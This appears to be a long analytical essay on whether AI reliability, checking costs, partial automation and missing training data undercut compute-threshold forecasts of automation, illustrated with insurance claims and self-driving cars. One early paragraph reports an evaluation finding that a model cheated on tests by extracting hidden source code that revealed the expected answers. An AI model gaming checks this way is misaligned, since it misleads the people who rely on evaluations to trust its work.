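Checking lets AI be used much earlier, at least for car claims, but it also keeps clerks in the work for longer. It raises the reliability at which AI replaces clerks on car claims from about 90 percent to 96.5 percent, because unchecked AI also has to be cheaper than checked AI.

These savings depend on checking being much quicker than doing the work. If the clerk has to reread the whole policy and call the customer, a check might cost $90, and AI would then need a success rate of 92 percent even if the checks caught every mistake. Software developers face a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes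 that take people substantial effort to correct.

Automatic checks are cheaper, but AI can sometimes pass them without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

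AI also tends to be weaker at work that is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements in November. The update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

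### Small errors over many steps

Mistakes also compound when a claim takes many steps to check. If AI gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole claim right only about 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To get 99 percent of claims right, it would need to get 99.98 percent of steps right.

This arithmetic is one reason people expect AI to fail at long tasks until it suddenly succeeds. Mertens and colleagues link it to the crashing-wave view, but the evidence doesn't fit pure compounding. If a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many steps, a success rate of 60 percent would fall to 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1 percent. Even on METR's steep curve for a single model, the success rate falls only to about 17 percent.

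AI may succeed more often than calculated because it can notice and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and success over 50 steps rises from 61 to 95 percent. This only works for mistakes that AI can undo. It can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but it may not be able to recover money it has paid to a fraudster.

### From 50 to 80 percent

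METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks have to be when a user needs a higher success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task at which each model succeeds 50 percent and 80 percent of the time:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 6.7 |
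| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon is twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80 percent horizon is shorter. Which model is more capable therefore depends on the success rate a company needs.

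The gaps between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons are probably smaller than they look. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten METR's curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. METR found that other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Errors in the estimated task lengths also widen the gaps. A rough correction for these errors gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 7 hours 40 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 15 minutes, a ratio of about six. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

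The break-even rule often requires much more than 80 percent. METR's curve gives a horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. By this formula, the model can do tasks of up to about 18 minutes at the 90 percent success rate that car claims need. The limit falls to 19 seconds at 99 percent, and to less than half a second at the 99.9 percent that house fires need.

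The last figure is only a rough guide. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its horizon was an hour at 50 percent reliability, about 15 minutes at 80 percent and, if the curve holds, less than a minute at 99 percent. Epoch AI argues that many real tasks require 95 percent reliability or more.

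One objection is that people are unreliable too. The people METR hired succeeded at only about half of the one-hour tasks they tried, but some lacked the right expertise, and the way METR paid them rewarded giving up early. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed human attempts in the estimates of task length and got time horizons 28 to 47 percent longer, though the rate at which they double barely changed.

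AI's success rate is lower on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam calculates from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is 12 to 21 times as long. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measure task length. METR's testers had never seen the projects they worked on, so they probably took longer than an experienced colleague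 would.

### Knowing when AI will fail

Two AI systems with the same success rate can be worth very different amounts to an insurer. Suppose both get 90 percent of car claims right and give a confidence score with each decision. Clerks check the 20 percent of claims with the lowest scores, at $30 each, and catch 95 percent of the failures among them. If those claims contain nine-tenths of all failures, the average cost per claim is $31. If the scores are no better than chance at identifying failures, it is $91, only slightly less than paying a clerk to handle every claim.

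Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of difference. They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Does the system get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Does it still work when someone rewords the instructions or a tool fails?
- Do its confidence scores match its results?
- How often does it break rules, and how badly?

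They turned these into 12 measures and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests from another benchmark, τ-bench. Each task was repeated five times.

Reliability improved only slightly over these two years, even though the models became much more accurate. The reliability gains were moderate on customer service and almost zero on GAIA. Newer models' confidence scores were closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA the scores were no better at separating successes from failures. The insurer needs that separation to decide which claims to check. On customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though the newest models broke the rules much less often.

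Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between attempts. The way they measure consistency may also explain part of the result. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always fails scores 1, the same as a model that always succeeds, while a model that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model's consistency score therefore falls when it improves from never succeeding to succeeding half the time, so a flat score doesn't show that more compute has stopped improving the model.

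### Self-driving cars

Epoch AI uses driving as its example of a task where AI needs a very high success rate, and driving also shows how long the last improvements can take. In 1995, a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98 percent of a 2,850-mile trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. A person still had to steer for about 50 miles, so the car needed someone in the driver's seat for the whole trip.

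Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip. By early 2026, Waymo was providing roughly 400,000 rides a week.

California requires companies to report how often their test drivers take over from the software. Google's drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015, and Waymo's about once every 11,000 miles in 2018, roughly a ninth as often. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half a million miles. The takeover and crash rates aren't directly comparable, because most takeovers wouldn't have ended in a crash, but they show why Waymo still needed people in most of its cars in 2018.

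Higher reliability also takes more testing to prove. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars are no more deadly than this, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made a similar calculation in 2016.

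Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025, too few to establish how their death rate compares with that of human drivers. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's own researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places.

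The losses from a failure can go far beyond the harm to the people involved. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. In the break-even rule, L would have to include the risk of losing the whole business.

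Waymo reached its safety record with expensive sensors, detailed maps, years of test driving and staff who can advise the cars remotely. A threshold stated only in training compute leaves out all of these.

### Does more compute make AI reliable?

A defender of compute thresholds can reply that reliability also improves with compute, so high-stakes work has a higher threshold. METR's data support this. The 80 percent horizon rose from 37 seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

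Rabanser and colleagues answer that capability guarantees reliability only when AI makes no mistakes, and that current models are far from that. Both sides could be right, since reliability may improve steadily but still take years to reach the level a task requires.

Suppose AI has just reached a 90 percent success rate on claims of a certain length, enough to take over the car claims. House-fire claims of the same length need 99.9 percent, and on Claude Opus 4.6's curve, reaching that would require a time horizon about 2,700 times as long. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI would take over the house-fire claims about four years after the car claims. Mertens and colleagues estimate that AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, cutting failures from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would take 15 to 19 years. It would take about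 12 if the odds of success keep rising as they have so far.

In the earlier example, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If car claims have a threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP and AI takes over house-fire claims four years later, the threshold for house-fire claims is 10³⁶ FLOP, the level at which Davidson's best guess is that AI can do every cognitive task. If the delay is 12 years, the threshold is 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A forecaster who used the success rate on car claims to set a single threshold for all claims checking would predict that clerks lose the rest of the work much sooner than they actually would.

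Both estimates extend trends well beyond the data, and a trend could also level off below 99.9 percent. In one of its alternative curves, METR assumed that AI fails at least one attempt in 200 even on the easiest tasks. If so, more compute would never get unchecked AI to 99.9 percent. AI could still take over house-fire claims if the clerks got one claim in 200 wrong, because it would then need a success rate of 99.4 percent. If the clerks got only one in 1,000 wrong, AI would need 99.8 percent and would never reach that rate.

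## Does a task pass to AI whole or in part?

An insurer that pays a clerk to review AI's decisions has automated only part of the work. Threshold models don't represent partial automation. Forecasters who use them calculate the economic gain by counting the tasks AI has taken over.

### From a share of tasks to a rise in output

When AI takes over half of all tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, output at least doubles. According to Davidson, automating any share x of tasks in this way multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x).

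The effect could be larger because AI could do far more of a task than people ever did. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. An insurer that can check a million extra claims gains little if it has nobody to sell more policies. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Here ρ is a negative number that describes how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. The further it is below zero, the closer the maximum effect comes to the minimum. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks would then raise output to between 1.25 and about 2 times its old level, automating half to between 2 and 8 times, and automating 75 percent to between 4 and 64 times.

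These ranges assume, among other things, that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks at once. If only half of them found new work, the range for half of all tasks would be 1.5 to 6 instead of 2 to 8.

The other premise is that AI matches people on the tasks it takes over. When people move into the other half of the tasks and double their output there, AI has to double its output too for total output to double. If it only produced as much as the displaced clerks had, total output would rise by about 37 percent. Davidson expects so much inference compute that AI would easily keep up in quantity, but making more decisions on a claim doesn't help if they are all poor.

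The formula also leaves out machines and buildings, which the full simulation includes. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI on every cognitive task, with no extra machines, would raise output about sixfold. That is less than the formula's eightfold maximum for half of the tasks.

### Weak links

The top of each range depends heavily on ρ, and other economists think the bottleneck is much tighter. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe tasks as "weak links," meaning that the scarcest task limits total output however much the economy produces of everything else. They measure the bottleneck by the elasticity of substitution. At their value of 0.3, if one task's output becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another's, buyers increase their relative use of it by only about 3 percent.

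Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds. His formula gives very different results at the two values:

| Share of tasks AI does | Minimum rise in output | Maximum at an elasticity of 2/3 | Maximum at an elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times | 7.2 times |
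| 90 percent | 10 times | 1,000 times | 27 times |

No one has directly measured the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily companies substitute machines for workers, which they regard as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. A review of many such estimates found an average of 0.3, but one recent study found 0.5 to 0.7, a range that includes Davidson's value. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent even though computing power grew enormously. They would expect this if cheap computing can't make up for a shortage of other things.

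In one calculation, AI does half of all paid human work, which accounts for a third of the economy, with unlimited productivity. Output rises by only about 18 percent, partly because the calculation leaves the output of every other task unchanged, so the displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent.

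In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, a task passes from people to machines at a single point, when both cost the same. The switch therefore doesn't raise productivity immediately. The gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in their estimates. In Davidson's simulation, by contrast, there is usually plenty of compute to run the AI by the time a task crosses its threshold, so much of the gain arrives immediately.

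Jones and Tonetti's history of automation gives some support to counting tasks. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth. This estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out how many tasks companies had automated each year. If the true rate was half as high, machines may have improved barely faster than people.

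Neither model gives much detail about what happens while a few tasks remain unautomated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth won't speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Faster clerks

AI can also help with a task without taking it over, which economists call augmentation. The simplest way to represent it is as a multiplier on people's time. If AI makes people m times faster at a share a of their work and doesn't affect the rest, output rises by a factor of

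1/(1 − a + a/m)

Suppose AI helps with half of the work. If it makes people twice as fast at that half, total output rises by a third. If it makes them ten times as fast, output rises by 82 percent, and as the speed-up grows, the gain approaches a doubling. A doubling is also the minimum effect of automating half of the tasks, so in calculating that minimum, automation can be treated as augmentation with a very large speed-up.

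Extra compute keeps raising output when AI does a whole task, but when AI only helps a worker do it, the worker's time sets a limit. If AI checks claims by itself, an insurer with twice as many chips can check twice as many claims. If a clerk needs 30 minutes per claim with AI's help, she can check only 16 in an eight-hour day, however many copies of the AI are running. Augmenting workers this way therefore leaves an economy far short of the eightfold maximum. A forecaster who counts a task as half automated because AI halves the time it takes will predict the first gain correctly but wrongly expect more gains as compute grows.

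### When every part has to be good

Both formulas treat the work as a set of separate pieces, but in many jobs the pieces depend on one another. aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives examples such as a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 with his O-ring model, named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

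Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the O-ring model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In the model, the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time between them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose an insurance clerk divides eight hours equally between reading the policy, examining the evidence, setting the payment and explaining the decision to the customer. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the four qualities multiplied together, that value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Now AI reads the policy instead, with a quality of only 1. The clerk can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other tasks, and the value of the day's work rises to about 19. Freeing the clerk's time therefore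 lowers the threshold for automation, since the insurer gains from using AI that is half as good as the clerk at reading policies.

Handing over each further task requires better AI than the one before. In this example, AI becomes worth using on one task at a quality of 0.84, on a second at 1.19, on a third at 2 and on the last at 8. A threshold model would give all four tasks the same compute requirement, because they are equally hard for AI. The last task requires AI four times as good as the clerk originally was, because by then the clerk spends the whole day on it.

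Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to adopt several tools together to gain anything, even when AI improves smoothly. Workers can earn more under partial automation, because the bottleneck tasks they still do become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indexes that add up each task's exposure to AI will overstate how many people AI displaces.

The same reasoning doesn't guarantee that people keep their jobs. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the remaining 10 percent. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that this depends on demand. If lawyers become cheaper and better, clients may buy more legal work, but otherwise the same work needs fewer lawyers. Gans also points out that wages become harder to predict once a company can credibly threaten to automate everything.

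### One check for many steps

The previous examples leave out the order in which people do things. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person then checks the result ("augmentation"). A step counts as automated only if its output goes into the next step without anyone checking it. A run of such steps that ends in a human check is a "chain".

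If checking takes time t and AI succeeds at the steps in the chain with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chain takes an average of

t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

of a person's time, because the worker has the AI try again until the result is right. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt.

Imagine that checking an insurance claim has ten steps, each of which takes a clerk ten minutes by hand. Asking AI for an attempt and checking it takes six minutes, whether it covers one step or all ten. The cheapest arrangement then depends on how often AI gets a step right:

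| AI's success rate per step | Cheapest arrangement | Clerk's time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | All by hand | 100 minutes |
| 70 percent | Chains of two or three steps | 59 minutes |
| 80 percent | Two chains of five steps | 37 minutes |
| 90 percent | One chain of ten steps | 17 minutes |
| 99 percent | One chain of ten steps | 7 minutes |

Using AI becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 60 percent for a single step, but at 55 percent for two neighbouring steps. The insurer therefore hands steps over to AI in pairs. This is a kind of sharp switch, but it depends on the cost of checking and on the neighbouring steps as well as on how good AI is at any one step.

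Now suppose a clerk has to do the fifth step by hand, perhaps because it means phoning the customer. AI does the first four steps in one chain and the last five in another, each with its own check. At a success rate of 99 percent, the clerk's time per claim rises from seven minutes to 23. Because AI does nine of the ten steps, the minimum formula would predict a tenfold rise in output, but the clerk processes only about 4.4 times as many claims as before.

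Demirer and colleagues show that AI may take over a step that people do better. In one of their examples, AI succeeds at the second of three steps only 30 percent of the time. On its own, that step takes less time by hand. But a person working on it would interrupt the chain, and the total time is 15.6 units if AI does all three steps, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever does it in less time, a person or AI. In another example, the same four steps are worth giving to AI only if the two that suit it are next to each other.

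These results assume that AI's attempts are independent, so that a step with a 30 percent success rate needs about three tries. But Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data suggests that an AI model that fails a task once usually keeps failing it. If so, retrying would waste the clerk's time, and chains would have to be more reliable than Demirer and colleagues' model implies. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. They concede that the time could grow with the chain's length, but say that chains would still be worthwhile if it grew slowly enough.

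Their evidence is more about where people use AI than how much they gain from it. They combined records of Claude use with two sources on the order of work: a catalogue of business processes written by practitioners, and an ordering of O\*NET tasks that a language model produced. People used AI on neighbouring steps far more often than chance would explain. Among similar steps in different workflows, people were more likely to use AI for those where it also did the surrounding steps. People used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps that suited it were scattered. This fits the theory, but neighbouring steps also tend to resemble each other, and conversation records can't show whether anyone checked the result.

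### Delegating and collaborating

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into automated ones, in which the user mostly hands over the task, and augmented ones, in which the user learns something, works on the task over several rounds or gets feedback.

During 2025 people seemed to be moving towards delegation. Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported in September that "directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a complete task, had risen from 27 to 39 percent of the total, and that automated use had overtaken augmented use for the first time. By November the order had reversed. Anthropic found that 52 percent of Claude app conversations that month were augmented, up five percentage points, and 45 percent were automated, down four. The augmented share was 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

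A simple threshold model would predict a steady rise in delegation over this period, because AI improved. The reversal is weak evidence against that model because the app and its users also changed. Anthropic mentions new features such as file creation. The Decoder reports that coding, the most common use, is moving from the app to Anthropic's programming interface, which lets other software send requests to Claude. A growing share of that traffic comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. If people who delegate coding leave the app, the remaining users will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work.

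Automated use was still dominant in Anthropic's API in November. It fell sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic's system classifies workflows. Neither figure therefore shows how much work companies have handed over to AI.

The labels also don't match the ones in economic models. If a user asks for a complete report and reads it before sending it to her manager, Anthropic counts the conversation as automated, but Demirer and colleagues would call the step augmented. Anthropic can't see what users do with the output. It launched a survey in April 2026 partly because it lacked information about Claude's effects outside these sessions (Anthropic, *Economic Index June 2026 Report*, 2026).

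Another measure suggests that people use AI for some of the work in many jobs, but not all of it. By November, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that this share had barely changed three months later. A task counts once someone has used Claude for it, so the measure doesn't show how many workers do so or how much of the task they still do themselves.

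### More code than software

Conversation records can't show whether AI raises final output. Software is a good place to look because developers leave records of both the code they write and the programs they publish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

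Under the augmentation formula, if AI makes developers 2.8 times as fast at one part of the work and releases rise 1.3-fold, that part must have taken roughly 36 percent of their time. The rest would be work that AI didn't speed up, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. This is only an illustration, since the 2.8 comes from the highest figure, a 180 percent increase, and some of the extra code may have been less useful. Users may also have no time for more programs, which would limit downloads.

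If the finding is typical, using AI for coding has so far raised output by much less than the whole value of coding, and the gain depends on tasks that people still do. A forecaster who treated coding as automated would have counted the whole value as a gain.

### When a sharp switch is close enough

Splitting tasks more finely can turn partial automation of one task into complete automation of smaller ones. If a clerk checks insurance claims with AI's help, the task is partly automated. But if the list separates reading the policy from deciding on the payment, AI may do all of the reading while the clerk still makes the decision. Korinek and Suh's tiny tasks make a sharp switch plausible in this way. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* uses a simple, fixed list and that real tasks may depend on each other in complicated ways.

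Splitting tasks into smaller ones makes each depend more on its neighbours, so fewer have a threshold of their own. A fixed list of tasks also leaves out new ones, such as checking AI's reading of a policy that the clerk used to read herself. Smaller tasks therefore work best where AI's output needs little checking or a computer can check it.

Demirer and colleagues show that, under some extra assumptions, combining the chains in many companies gives an economy-wide formula of the same general type as Davidson's. A forecaster could then keep the formula for output and reconsider only how quickly the share of automated tasks rises with compute. That share would depend on how companies arrange their work as well as on what AI can do.

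Partial automation even makes one of Davidson's premises more realistic. He notes that the time workers need to change jobs matters less if AI takes over only part of each job, because workers can stay in their jobs and do more of the remaining work. For example, a clerk who no longer has to read policies can start on the next decision the same afternoon.

Assuming a sharp switch misleads most when AI helps with nearly all work but replaces people at little of it. If AI made people five times as fast at 90 percent of their work, output would rise about 3.6-fold. If a forecaster counted that 90 percent as automated, the forecast increase would be at least tenfold, and a thousandfold at Davidson's maximum. The same error affects forecasts of AI research, because Davidson uses the same formula there. He calculates that automating half of research tasks would more than double yearly progress.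 If AI instead made researchers twice as fast at that half, progress would rise by a third, and the next training run would arrive later than in his simulation.

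## What if a task lacks data or feedback, not compute?

Suppose AI handles most insurance claims but clerks still settle the disputed ones. In a threshold model, this can only mean that developers haven't yet used enough compute. But they may lack the data or feedback AI needs to learn to settle disputes, and a larger training run wouldn't provide it.

Training finds patterns in data. It can't supply a fact that the data don't contain, such as which garages in a town pad their repair bills. The scaling laws put numbers on this limit. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the prediction error of their language models with the formula

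error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The first number is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one. With ten billion tokens, the last term is 0.65, so the error can't fall below 2.34 at any model size. A model with only a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reaches 2.22.

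Developers can train on the same text several times, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that this adds little after about four passes. Developers are far from this limit with general text because they have collected trillions of tokens, but they may have almost no data for disputed claims.

### No record to learn from

Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's post about a talk by the AI researcher Jason Wei, discusses why a system that solves olympiad maths problems fails at translating Tlingit, a language of Alaska and western Canada. A simple explanation is that the internet holds very little Tlingit, but an enormous amount of French. The post instead argues that AI masters what people can easily check, but a Tlingit speaker can check a translation as easily as a French speaker can.

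More capable models can do more with little data. In 2024 Google tested Gemini 1.5 on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar of about 500 pages, a dictionary and some 400 translated sentences, the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Compute reduced the amount of data needed because the model could use what it had learned from other languages, but a linguist still had to write the grammar.

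Some kinds of work produce a good record as a by-product. Software companies keep every version of their code, including the bugs and the engineers' repairs. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, data companies buy these archives so that developers can give a model the broken version and see whether it finds a fix. An insurer's files are less useful because they contain the customer's form, the photographs and the final payment, but not the phone call that made the clerk suspect the customer was lying. The payment may also have been wrong, so an AI that imitates the files will copy the clerks' mistakes.

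### No way to score attempts

Reinforcement learning can train a model on a task even when there is no record of people doing it. A developer builds a feedback environment, the model attempts the task there many times, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Because the model isn't imitating anyone, it can become better than the best people, as AI did at Go.

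The model learns nothing this way from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

If a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, 128 attempts give it a 72 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.1 percent the chance is 12 percent, and the developer would need about 2,300 attempts to raise it to 90 percent. More compute lets the developer make more attempts and train a larger model, which is likely to start with a higher success rate. The threshold picture is right in this respect, because a task can be unlearnable for one model and learnable for its successor with the same grader.

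All this depends on scoring attempts quickly and cheaply. Suppose a developer wants to train AI on 10,000 disputed claims, with 128 attempts at each. That produces 1.28 million decisions. If a clerk has to score them, at $30 and 20 minutes each, one round costs about $38 million and takes more than 200 years of one clerk's working time. Doubling the chips would only double the number of decisions waiting to be scored. For other work, the feedback comes too late. A company that enters a new market may need five years to learn whether this was wise, and it can't go back and try the alternative.

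Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He says the two are proportional, but he is generalising from the history of deep learning, and nobody has measured the proportion. Easy checking isn't enough, since anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's share prices but making an accurate one is hard. Wei accordingly limits his prediction to tasks that are possible to solve.

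Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to rank every American occupation by how well it suits this kind of training. They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET on eight features, such as how reliably someone can verify the result, how easily a computer can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback comes. Tasks that need a body scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, data entry clerks came first with 76. Insurance claims and policy processing clerks, whom O\*NET lists separately from the adjusters who investigate losses, came ninth with 70.

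The ranking differs from older measures of exposure to AI, which are mostly based on what language models can already help with. Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists rank high on those measures and low on this one. Power plant operators rank low on those and high on this one, because their work involves little text but has checkable results in a setting that a computer can simulate. Two other AI models produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.97. This makes it less likely that the ranking is a quirk of one model, but it doesn't test whether the ranking predicts what AI will learn.

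The scores also depend on who does the task. Drafting a letter gets a higher score for a legal secretary, who mostly works from templates, than for a chief executive.

### Which skills advanced first

The order of progress since 2024 fits Wei's rule fairly well. OpenAI trained o1, the first of the current reasoning models, on maths and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, and maths and coding became the areas with the most environments. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, another investor's post, credits this kind of progress to clean and easy scoring, and adds that most valuable work is harder to verify.

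The olympiad's solutions, however, are proofs several pages long, which people marked by hand. Alexander Wei, a researcher on OpenAI's olympiad project, said at the time that progress on such proofs meant going beyond rewards that are easy to verify. Developers can evidently train AI on some work that has no answer key, at least where experts agree on what counts as correct.

Maths and code also have large public records, which is partly why Erdil expected AI to automate programming early, and customers pay well for help with code. So their fast progress doesn't show how much was due to scoring alone. Barber and Denain's interviewees give a reason to doubt that progress there carries over to everything else. One founder told them that maths tasks are easy to create but that the skills transfer less well to other work, and another interviewee thought demand for maths tasks might be shrinking.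 Growth had moved to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and developers were buying new environments for it.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge.

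The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain why computers had replaced some kinds of work more than others. Programmers had to write down every step, so computers took over work that followed explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive factory work. They did much less to replace managers, who rely on judgment, or cleaners, who rely on seeing and moving. Many of the jobs that computers replaced paid mid-range wages, and employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale.

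Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings so that a machine needs less judgment, as in a warehouse laid out for robots, or they can let the machine infer the rules from examples. In 2014 he found the results of machine learning erratic. It has since overcome the paradox in Polanyi's own example, face recognition, because developers had millions of labelled photographs of faces and didn't have to explain how recognition works.

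AI can learn tacit knowledge if skilled people leave a record of what they do and someone can tell good results from bad. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant trained on past conversations, especially those of the best agents. Across 5,172 agents, problems solved per hour rose by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most and the best agents gained little, probably because the assistant was passing on what the best agents already knew. The study shows that AI can pick up tacit skill, but the agents still handled the conversations, so it doesn't show that AI can replace them.

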